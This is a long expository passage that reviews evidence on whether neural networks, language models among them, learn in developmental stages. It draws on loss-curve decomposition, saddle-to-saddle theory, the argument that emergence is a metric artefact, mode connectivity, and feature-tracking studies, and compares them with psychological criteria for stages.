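Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a three-layer transformer with about nine million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on the 5,000 digits of 1,250 answers. Predicting the digit at each position in the answer is a separate skill, and so is carrying. For example, to get the tens digit of 147 + 235, the model has to add the 1 carried from 7 + 5.

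Grouping the tokens by their plain loss curves largely separated the digit positions, which the model learns at clearly different rates, but it did not separate tokens that involve a carry from those that don't. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. This is hardly better than chance, since nearly half of all such sums carry into the tens place and about half into the hundreds. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the corresponding group involved a carry, and the group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries.

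The team repeated the analysis with other ways of dividing the loss:

| What the researchers grouped | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss divided among random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss divided among high-curvature directions, found with the checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
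| Loss divided among high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

For the English experiment, they trained a model of about 40 million parameters on Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and followed 12,600 tokens. They dropped four of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. They counted a description as simple if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the group at each position they used in the label. For example, one group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve showed an apparent breakthrough. When they grouped the plain loss curves instead, they saw breakthroughs only very early in training.

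When the loss attributed to another direction fell for one group of phrases, it rose for a second group. Phrases in the first group rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Those in the second look similar but do something else, such as list items. Averaging over both groups would hide much of this movement even if it all happened at the same time.

### How far the checks go

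POLCA found a skill, carrying, that the plain loss curves did not reveal. This is its most secure result because it was checked against known answers. But finding a coherent skill is not itself evidence that the network learned it suddenly. Random directions isolated the carrying skill almost as well as POLCA did, with a purity of 90%, yet only 3% of the groups along those directions had a late breakthrough.

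The evidence for jumps depends on the dating formula, which returns a date for any curve, however gradual, because the formula's value is always largest somewhere. Chen and colleagues applied it to rising scores, where it marks the start of a rise, but on a falling loss the formula as written marks the end of the fall. For example, if the loss runs 10, 10, 10, 6, 2, 2, 2 and Δ is one step, the formula's value is largest at the first 2. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the date as the start of a breakthrough. Unless they reversed the sign in their calculations, a drop that began before step 1,000 could count as a late one.

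The cutoff at step 1,000 excludes curves that fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because they are dated near the beginning of training. But a gentle S-shaped decline over several thousand steps would still count, and theorists can derive such curves for simple networks from equations with no discontinuity.

The grouping may favour steps too. Curves that all drop at the same moment form a dense group, while those that decline at many different rates are spread out, so the algorithm is more likely to discard them as outliers. Before grouping, the procedure also leaves out about half of the tokens for each direction (47% in the addition experiment and 53% in English) because their loss rose along that direction.

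The comparison with random directions is the best check the team ran against this worry. If grouping and dating were enough to produce late breakthroughs, random directions should have produced them too, and they hardly did. But POLCA uses the directions along which the loss curves most sharply, and the loss allotted to those directions may well bend more too. The check therefore rules out an artefact of grouping and dating alone, but not one that comes from the choice of directions. The team also chose the directions and the grouping settings for their performance on the addition task, so the 97% partly reflects tuning.

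Kangaslahti and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on learning they knew to be gradual, which would show how many breakthroughs it reports when there are none. They also did not report results for other seeds, so it is unclear whether the same groups would appear again, or at the same points in training.

The breakthroughs may also be an artifact of how researchers divide the loss. In the English model, the plain loss for each group of tokens changed smoothly, so the model's predictions of those tokens did not suddenly improve. Only the part of the loss assigned to one direction changed suddenly, and that part depends on the set of directions researchers choose. Any steady decline can be written as a sum of jumps. For example, a fall from 100 to 0 is also a hundred falls of 1 at different times. To show that the jumps are more than an artifact, researchers would need evidence that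 the chosen directions correspond to separate mechanisms in the network.

Minniti and colleagues took a first step toward this with a small transformer that learned to turn digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate components from its training history, using a method that didn't require the components to grow in sudden steps. Three built up almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others built up in separate periods between about training steps 250 and 1,500. The team then built a simpler model out of such components, and it chose the same next word as the transformer about 85% of the time. But number names follow a few well-known rules. The researchers had not tried the method on ordinary language, and they thought that complex skills might develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

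### What the view implies for the criteria

If training is a series of small transitions, individual skills meet the criterion of abruptness but the network as a whole does not. Even for a single skill, only the behaviour may change abruptly. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), a model gradually builds internal features that have little visible effect before it suddenly masters a task. The sudden improvement would then be the end of a long development.

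This view does not meet the concurrence criterion across skills, because it explains smooth curves by skills arriving at different times. Piaget's theory had the same problem with the lags in the clay test. The view does allow concurrence, but only among tasks that share a component. In the experiment with the shared question, every task that lacked only the shared part should improve as soon as the network learns it.

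A single transition can be a qualitative change, because a network that has found the right three bits performs a computation it could not perform before. But gaining a skill is not enough to count as entering a new stage, just as a child does not enter a new stage merely by learning to add.

The original hypothesis treats quanta as independent, which rules out structural coherence. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a hierarchy of dependent skills might be more realistic, and the BERT experiments support this suggestion. When Chen and colleagues penalised attention to grammatical neighbours throughout training, the model did not develop the grammatical abilities that normally follow. Such dependencies could link a few skills, but a chain of two or three is much smaller than the organised whole Piaget had in mind.

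This view predicts a roughly invariant order of skills, with the most useful learned first, but only among networks trained on the same data. The order should change with the data, whereas Piaget expected children in different cultures to go through his stages in the same order. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple tasks and on composite tasks that contained them. The networks learned the simple tasks first when the composite tasks were only slightly more common, but when the composite tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before the simple tasks they contained.

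## The case that change is continuous and stages are only a description

On the third view, nothing in the network jumps, whereas on the previous two, either its whole organisation or a single skill does. Each gradient step moves the parameters slightly, and a long series of such steps produces everything that looks like a stage or a transition. Saying that a language model is in stage LM4 may then be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why the model changes as it does at that point in training.

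Psychologists developed this position to explain how children learn. In a 2009 paper, *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland contrasted two explanations for why a child seems to follow a rule. In the first, the child has stored the rule, and development replaces one rule with the next. In the second, the child's knowledge lies in the strengths of many connections, and small changes in those strengths make the behaviour look more and more rule-like. They defended the second explanation with a simulated network that reproduced most of the data on how children learn balance-scale problems.

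The claim that change is gradual and the claim that stages explain nothing need separate support. An embryo grows gradually, yet its stage of growth may explain how it moves. Conversely, a network could make a real jump for reasons nobody understands.

### What a stage would have to explain

Brainerd distinguished three uses of the word "stage". Some writers use it as a metaphor, with nothing measurable in mind. Others use it descriptively, dividing a behaviour's change with age into a few consecutive segments. They choose the divisions for economy and elegance, so several different divisions can be equally valid. The third use is explanatory, and it requires the theorist to describe behaviours that change, propose an earlier cause that ties them together, and provide a way to measure that cause without measuring the behaviours.

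Brainerd called the last requirement the litmus test. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst answers that the boy is in the oral stage. Unless the analyst can detect the oral stage by something other than sucking and similar habits, the answer only repeats that the boy sucks his thumb.

George Coghill's model of movement in salamander embryos, published in 1929, seems to pass. Coghill described five stages, from the first muscular contractions to swimming, and paired each with events in the nervous system that a researcher can measure separately. Saying that an embryo contracts when lightly touched because it is in the flexure stage is therefore informative, since the stage refers to the state of the embryo's nerves.

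Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries of LM4 using the LLC, which they estimated from the model's parameters. So "the model completes repeated names because it is in LM4" is not circular in the way it would be if LM4 simply meant the span in which the model gets better at such things. A critic could still object that the LLC is just another measure of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because the estimator works by recording losses, and the loss measures behaviour.

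The LLC depends on how the loss changes when a checkpoint's weights are changed slightly, not on how well the checkpoint performs. Two networks can therefore have the same loss but different LLCs. The regression network kept improving on typical exercises while its LLC first rose and then fell, so nobody could have worked out the LLC curve from the loss curve alone.

The LLC therefore meets the requirement of independent measurement fairly well. It does worse on the requirement of an earlier cause, because it summarises the geometry around the network at a given moment and does not show what caused the next change. One way to look for a causal link would be to alter the LLC during training, while changing as little else as possible, and see whether in-context learning then appears at a different time.

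The previous-token and induction heads are closer to Coghill's nerves. Researchers can identify them from their attention patterns, without checking whether the model's predictions have improved, and can disable them to see what the model loses. But the heads explain the behaviour, and the label LM4 adds no explanation unless the heads also account for other changes in that span. For Brainerd, the behaviours of an explanatory stage belong together because they share a cause. So far, the language model's spans are descriptive stages, although researchers know the cause of one important change within them.

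### A step from a smooth equation

The claim that change is gradual has stronger support, because theorists can derive step-like learning from equations that contain no jump. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) does this for deep linear networks, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs. The simplest such network has one hidden layer between its input and output.

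Suppose such a network learns the properties of animals and plants. We can mathematically split the link between items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. The distinction between animals and plants is a strong pattern because it affects many properties of many items, while the distinction between two kinds of bird is a weak one.

For a single pattern, let *a* be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden layer and *b* the strength from the hidden layer to the output. The network reproduces the pattern with strength *u* = *ab*, and its error is ½(*s* − *ab*)². In the limit of very small gradient steps,

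d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*).

Each connection grows in proportion to the other, so neither grows quickly while both are weak. If they start out equal, the product rule gives

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, slow at the end because *s* − *u* is small, and fast in between. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*u*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*)),

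where *u*₀ is the starting value. The network is halfway to learning the pattern at time ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2*s*), and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.197/*s*. One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 1,000 steps if η is 0.001.

| Strength *s* | Starting value *u*₀ | 10% learned | Halfway | 90% learned | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
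| 1 | 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 |

The network learns the strongest pattern first and the others in turn, but nothing in the equation marks where a stage begins or ends. In the last two rows, the rise takes the same time, but the network with the smaller starting value takes twice as long to reach the halfway point. Its rise looks sharper on a chart of the whole run only because the delay before it is longer.

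Smaller starting values also put more time between the rises. When all three patterns start at 0.001, each rise begins at about the time the previous one ends. When they all start at 0.000001, there are gaps between the rises, and the halfway points are at 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The first pattern is 90% learned at 2.17, and the second doesn't reach 10% until 3.08. A researcher looking for plateaus would see distinct stages in the second case, although the network learns the same patterns in the same order and each rise takes just as long.

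The network also keeps changing during a plateau. While *u* is small, it grows almost exponentially. With *s* = 1, it becomes a thousand times larger every 3.45 units of time, which equals the extra wait in the last row of the table. The connection grows fastest, relative to its size, when its effect is too small to notice.

Change that follows a smooth equation can therefore meet the psychologists' criterion of abruptness if the starting value is small enough, so an abrupt transition is not by itself evidence against continuous change.

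The exact solution assumes that the patterns do not interfere with one another and that *a* and *b* start out equal. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. They also found that a network with S-shaped units learned the same task in much the same way, but warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

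### Plateaus in other networks

Later work extends the explanation to more realistic networks using saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, like a mountain pass with a valley on either side. The gradient is small near a saddle, so a network that comes close to one changes slowly and its loss levels off. Once the network has moved far enough away, the loss drops. The network may then approach another saddle, a pattern theorists call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

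*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows where many of these saddles come from. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best solution, which is still imperfect. A network with two hidden neurons computes the same function if its first neuron has the same weights and its second neuron's weights are all zero. The larger network's gradient is also zero, because a small change to only the second neuron's incoming weights, or only its outgoing weight, has no effect while the others are zero. But changing both together may lower the loss, in which case this solution is a saddle.

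The same construction works for other kinds of unit, including the attention heads of a transformer. A network that moves from saddle to saddle therefore brings its units into use a few at a time. Zhang and colleagues identified two reasons why the units or patterns don't all grow together:

- **Differences in the data.** In linear networks, strong patterns grow faster than weak ones, as in the table above.
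- **Differences in the starting weights.** In some other networks, including a simplified form of attention, a unit with a small head start pulls far ahead. If growth follows d*v*/d*t* = *v*², a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.008 has only reached 0.038.

These two mechanisms imply different ways to remove a plateau. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the patterns in the data equal strength, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the simplified attention network still had plateaus, though shorter ones. Adding heads to the attention network also shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting values were closer together, but widening the linear network made little difference. In both networks, the plateaus became gradually shorter as the starting weights increased.

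These results count against treating a plateau as a boundary that every network of a given kind must reach. A plateau's length, and even its existence, can depend on how large a researcher makes the network's random starting weights. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned solutions roughly in order from simpler to more complex, but the plateaus were less distinct. Identifying stages by their plateaus could miss that progression.

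But the theory also gives some support to the view that stages are real. Near each saddle, the network computes approximately what a smaller network could compute, and the next step brings one or more new units into use. A solution that uses two attention heads may differ in kind from one that uses a single head, even though the path between them is smooth. So a smooth equation doesn't show that dividing training into stages is only a description. Zhang and colleagues don't yet know whether their list of saddles is complete, but they point out that if it is, a plateau would show that the network had arrived at a solution that a narrower network could also reach.

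They analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, though they also simulated deeper ones. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deeper networks leave the first saddle. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. They proved that along the best escape route, a single pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers, much as in a linear network. For attention, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which other weights grow first while those that control attention stay close to zero. As in the linear case, the wait grows only logarithmically as the starting weights are made smaller.

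Saddle-to-saddle theory does not apply to every network. Networks with S-shaped units probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, and networks with large random starting weights usually don't either. The theory also does not apply to the language model's third span, LM3, because it describes solutions that become more complex and the LLC fell during LM3.

Transformers provide more direct evidence of gradual preparation. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that the attention patterns a model needed were already improving while its loss stayed level. Intervening directly on attention significantly changed the length of the plateau. Attention patterns come closer to passing Brainerd's test than the LLC does, because they are separate from the predictions they help to produce, and changing them altered when the loss improved. A slow process inside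 the network causes the improvement, so explaining it doesn't require a stage.

### Steps that come from the scoring

Saxe and colleagues explained how smooth learning can produce a real step in performance. Another argument for continuity is that the step is an artifact of how researchers chose to score the network. This argument was first made about model size. Researchers had reported that "emergent abilities" appeared suddenly in large language models above a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the metric.

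Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
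| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model's exact-match score barely moves. As accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.11 to 0.60. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in accuracy throughout. A small test can also make an ability seem entirely absent. On 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.001 will get zero about nine times out of ten.

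Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. A larger test also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

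The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from a single run. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* dates a skill's arrival to when exact-match accuracy first passes a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 50% to pass on one-token answers, but about 93% to pass on ten-token answers. Two skills that improve together could therefore seem to arrive at different times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claimed jump with a continuous score and different prompts, and looking for internal measures that begin to change earlier.

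#### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps do pass such tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams using two continuous scores, the probability the model gives to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities for all the options. Accuracy and both continuous scores began to improve noticeably once the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level. But a curve can bend without being discontinuous, and the smooth equation for linear networks also produces curves that stay flat and then bend.

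*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words the model produced. An all-or-nothing score can't easily explain these changes, but the change inside the network could still have been fast and smooth.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a more unusual reply, based on comparing many runs that differed only in their random numbers. They made 80 versions of a half-billion-parameter language model by replacing its final layers with different random values, then trained each version further on news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the training data, the models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at or above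 the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the team measured the loss on the answers, which is continuous.

They also trained small transformers to add numbers, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Each model either had the skill or largely lacked it, but the share that had it rose gradually with model size, even at sizes where the most common score jumped from low to high.

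However, finished models can fall into two groups without any model having jumped during training. In the linear network, if training stops at time 5, a run that started at 0.001 has learned 96% of a pattern of strength 1, while one that started at 0.000001 has learned 2%. If starting values were spread evenly over many powers of ten, most runs would end up having learned almost all of the pattern or almost none of it, even though every run followed the same smooth equation.

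Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations within single runs. These cases are evidence against the scoring argument in its general form, but they don't refute the argument from linear networks, where the loss is continuous and still shows visible steps.

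Checkpoints from the middle of a transition would test whether change is continuous better than the shape of the curve does. In the linear network, a checkpoint halfway through the rise reproduces the new pattern at half strength. Schapiro and McClelland similarly predicted that, if change is continuous, children in a transition should be partly sensitive to the new factor. If a network instead used its old method on some inputs and a fully formed new one on the rest, the change could not be described as smooth growth in the strength of a single pattern.

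## Whether boundaries mark a change in kind

Two networks can perform equally well but use different methods. Suppose a network has to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as "(()())" is. It could keep track of the nesting, or it could count the brackets and accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. Both methods give the right answer on all of the training data if it contains no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't nested. A researcher can test the network on "))((" to find out which method it uses.

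Two checkpoints on either side of a boundary differ in kind, in the plainest sense, if they use different algorithms. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of the bracket test, in which two models are similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unharmed. For example, changing the background of an image harms a classifier that relies on the background but not one that relies on the object's shape, so the two classifiers count as different.

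For most of what a language model does, nobody knows which algorithms it might be using, so researchers rely on less direct evidence. They can compare features, the things a network represents internally, such as whether a noun is plural. They can also test whether a smooth path of low loss connects the checkpoints before and after the boundary.

### The path between two networks

If two networks compute the same thing in the same way, a blend of their parameters should work too. The blends lie on a straight line,

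*w*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)*w*_A + *s* *w*_B,

where *s* runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the networks are linearly mode connected. If it rises in between, there is a barrier.

Lubana and colleagues argue that two trained networks use different mechanisms if a barrier of high loss lies on the straight line between them, even after their neurons are reordered to match. They trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position indicated the correct class, and others on pictures without boxes. The straight lines between the two groups had barriers, even after reordering. But the team easily found curved paths of low loss between the same classifiers, so only the straight line helps to show whether their mechanisms differ.

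In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between copies of the language model BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differed only in their random seeds. The copies formed two clusters, with barriers between the clusters but not within them. Models in one cluster tended to ignore word order, and so to conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the cat scared the dog. Models in the other relied more on syntax. Those near the edge of the syntactic cluster behaved a little more like models in the first, so the division was not perfectly sharp.

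Both studies compare separate, fully trained networks. Checkpoints from a single run are harder to compare because the earlier one usually has a higher loss. The usual definition of a barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) repeats, subtracts the average loss of the two endpoints from the highest loss on the line between them, and assumes that the endpoints have about the same loss. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) allows for unequal endpoints by measuring how far the loss rises above a straight line between their two losses. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) counts a barrier only where a blend of the two networks is worse than both endpoints.

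These rules can give different results even for the simplest smooth learning. In the linear network with one pattern of strength 1, the two connections stay equal as they grow. The loss is 0.5 before the network learns the pattern and 0 afterwards. On the straight line between these two states, where both connections equal *s*, the loss is ½(1 − *s*²)², which falls all the way from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1.

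| How the barrier is measured | Barrier in the linear network |
|---|---|
| Highest loss minus the average of the endpoints | 0.25 |
| Largest rise above the line between the endpoint losses | 0.065 |
| Largest rise above the worse endpoint | 0 |

This line has no hump, and training moves the network along it, yet two of the rules indicate a barrier. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applies the averaging rule to consecutive checkpoints of language models with 60 to 350 million parameters. Early in training, when the loss falls quickly, that rule can indicate a barrier even when the descent is smooth. The strictest rule has the opposite weakness, because it gives zero even though the network has learned something new.

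A loss barrier on the straight line between two checkpoints is not conclusive evidence of a change in kind either. If training follows a curved valley, that line can cross the valley's side even though the network stayed on the floor. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* found that networks trained with a repeatedly restarted learning rate tended to move over barriers, but its experiments did not support the claim that they were moving from one minimum to another. Lubana and colleagues' argument also concerns networks whose loss is already close to its minimum, unlike the loss of checkpoints in the middle of training.

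A flat path does not prove that two networks are alike either. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss has higher curvature in the middle of such paths than at the ends, which tends to confine a network to one end when training is noisy. The path test therefore works best alongside a direct test of what each checkpoint computes.

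### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

The clearest case of training that moves between different kinds of solution comes from a network with only 18 parameters. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) trained it to compress each input of six numbers, only one of them nonzero, into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions.

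The network assigns each input an arrow in a plane. If four arrows point to the corners of a square, the network reproduces those four inputs perfectly, because perpendicular arrows don't interfere and opposite ones produce negative signals, which the network sets to zero. But the square leaves out the other two inputs, which gives a loss of 1/9, or about 0.111. A pentagon represents five inputs and a hexagon all six, but neighbouring arrows then interfere somewhat.

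Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at these arrangements, and calculated the exact LLC for some of them.

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The constant guess is 1/12, the sixth input's average value. In the plain pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and bias can vary within limits without affecting the loss. The hexagon needs particular values for all three, and each adds ½ to the LLC.

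These solutions differ in kind, since each represents a particular number of inputs in a particular arrangement. To watch training move between them, the team started some runs from a slightly disturbed square and another 400 from settings that a Bayesian learner would find likely after 100 examples. The loss levelled off near the values the theory gives for known arrangements, so a plateau in this network marks a period spent at one solution. The loss then dropped to the next of these values, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. One sequence went from variants of the square to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a constant guess.

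However, the researchers chose the disturbed squares to make transitions easier to see. The most distinctive transition in the Bayesian experiments was from the pentagon to the hexagon, which theory predicted at about 600 examples and the team observed between 600 and 700. The gradient runs never made this transition, so knowing the available solutions is not enough to predict which transitions training will make. The team also catalogued 18 families of arrangements for this tiny network, so even a small network can have many solutions that differ in kind.

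### Two methods with the same loss

In the toy model, the later arrangements are both different from the earlier ones and better. The bracket problem separates difference from improvement, because two different methods, nesting and counting, have the same loss on the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026) used this problem in *Patterning* to test whether the LLC influences which method a transformer learns.

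A Bayesian learner favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss by a factor of about *n*^Δλ, where *n* is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference in local learning coefficient (LLC). With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the factor is about 10,000. If gradient training behaves similarly, raising the LLC of one solution should lead more networks to learn the other.

Wang and Murfet studied 30 trained models, some of which counted brackets while others tracked nesting. They estimated how each model's LLC would change if a given training example had more weight. Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and adding more of them should make the nesting method more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type in a different pattern, and adding more of them should make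 the counting method more complex. Both methods reject both kinds of string, so the added examples don't directly teach a model the difference between counting and nesting.

The researchers made a new dataset with extra strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset. They then tested the models on strings like "))((". A model that tracks nesting gets nearly all of these right, and a model that counts gets nearly all of them wrong.

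| Training data | Method the change should favour | Average accuracy on strings like "))((" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. As the researchers intended, these strings raised the LLC of nesting models and hardly changed that of counting models. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the results in the intended direction, but the LLC did not change as intended. It fell for both methods, and much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

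Extra strings also change the gradients at every step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the LLC as the cause. But it links the LLC to a choice between two real algorithms with the same training loss. The experiment compares the end points of separate runs, so it doesn't show that a single network switches from one algorithm to the other.

### Following features through a language model

Nobody has a catalogue of solutions for a language model, but researchers can follow its features with a tool called a crosscoder. This is a small network that learns one list of features to describe the internal activity of several checkpoints. For a piece of text *x*, it approximates the activity at checkpoint *t* as

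∑ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,ₜ + a constant.

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* responds to the text, and *d*ᵢ,ₜ is the vector that represents the feature at checkpoint *t*. The value of *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the same for all checkpoints. The crosscoder's training penalises unnecessary features, so when a feature is absent from a checkpoint, its *d*ᵢ,ₜ shrinks almost to zero. The length of *d*ᵢ,ₜ therefore shows how strongly the feature is present.

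Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the randomly initialised networks and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly, and most of these were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and passed the 60% mark was present for nearly all the rest of training. After step 1,000, training mostly added features and kept them.

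Around the same step, the directions of most features changed so much that the old and new ones were nearly perpendicular. By then, the model's loss was close to the lowest it could reach using only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Ge and colleagues call this a move from a "statistical learning phase" to a "feature learning phase". These results are good evidence of an early change in kind, but the change of direction is weaker evidence than it looks. A feature that barely exists before step 1,000 may have no meaningful earlier direction to compare with, and a network could also represent the same feature in a new direction without computing anything new.

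Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features matter for a particular task, choosing the verb form that agrees with its subject. They studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, usually comparing three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without it, and expressed the effects as shares across the three checkpoints. Here are some features of the Pythia model, with checkpoints labelled by the number of tokens seen in training:

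| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about level while its features kept changing. Of the 100 features with the largest effects, the most important were mainly shared by the 4-billion and 286-billion-token checkpoints, but many others mattered at only one. During training, detectors for grammatical classes replaced detectors for particular tokens. In BLOOM, a model trained on text in many languages, some features specific to one language merged into features shared by several.

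The shift from word endings to grammatical classes looks like a change of strategy. It continued while the score was flat, so a boundary placed by accuracy alone would miss it. But the descriptions depend on researchers' reading of example texts, and three checkpoints are too few to tell whether the shift happened at a particular moment.

Old features also remained in use beside new ones. BLOOM's detector for relative pronouns, such as "who" and "que", had almost equal shares at all three checkpoints. Ge and colleagues likewise found that several features in turn became the largest contributor in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", but the earlier ones did not disappear. This pattern counts against a sharp division if a stage must replace the organisation before it, but it is not decisive, because a network could keep its old features and combine them in a new way.

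### What the phase diagram means by a phase

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report a phase transition early in the training of Pythia-1.4B. They looked at how a model's representation of a document changes from layer to layer, using two numbers:

*u* = |*δ*|² / √(tr *C*²) and *d* = (tr *C*)² / tr *C*².

The vector *δ* is the average token representation in this document minus the average in other documents, and the matrix *C* describes how the document's tokens vary around their average. The larger *u* is, the easier it is to tell the document apart from others. *d* is the number of directions in which its tokens vary, so if they vary equally in *k* directions, *d* is *k*.

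Plotting these two numbers layer by layer traces a path for each document. In eight trained models, the paths entered the same small region and stayed there. In most of 156 untrained networks, they drifted towards extremes where documents became indistinguishable or their tokens nearly identical. The team calls these two outcomes the working phase and the drifting phase.

Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of points from the later layers in the working region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. In the same interval, each layer's tendency to continue the previous layer's movement dropped to near zero. A third measure, which shows whether neighbouring paths draw together, became positive without a jump.

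In this study, a phase is a type of path through the layers, not an algorithm. All eight trained models were in the working phase, though they came from five architecture families and had different training data. The transition also comes less than 0.4% of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly formed much later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The phase diagram is good evidence that a network that has barely begun to learn differs in kind from a working one, but it doesn't divide the rest of training into stages.

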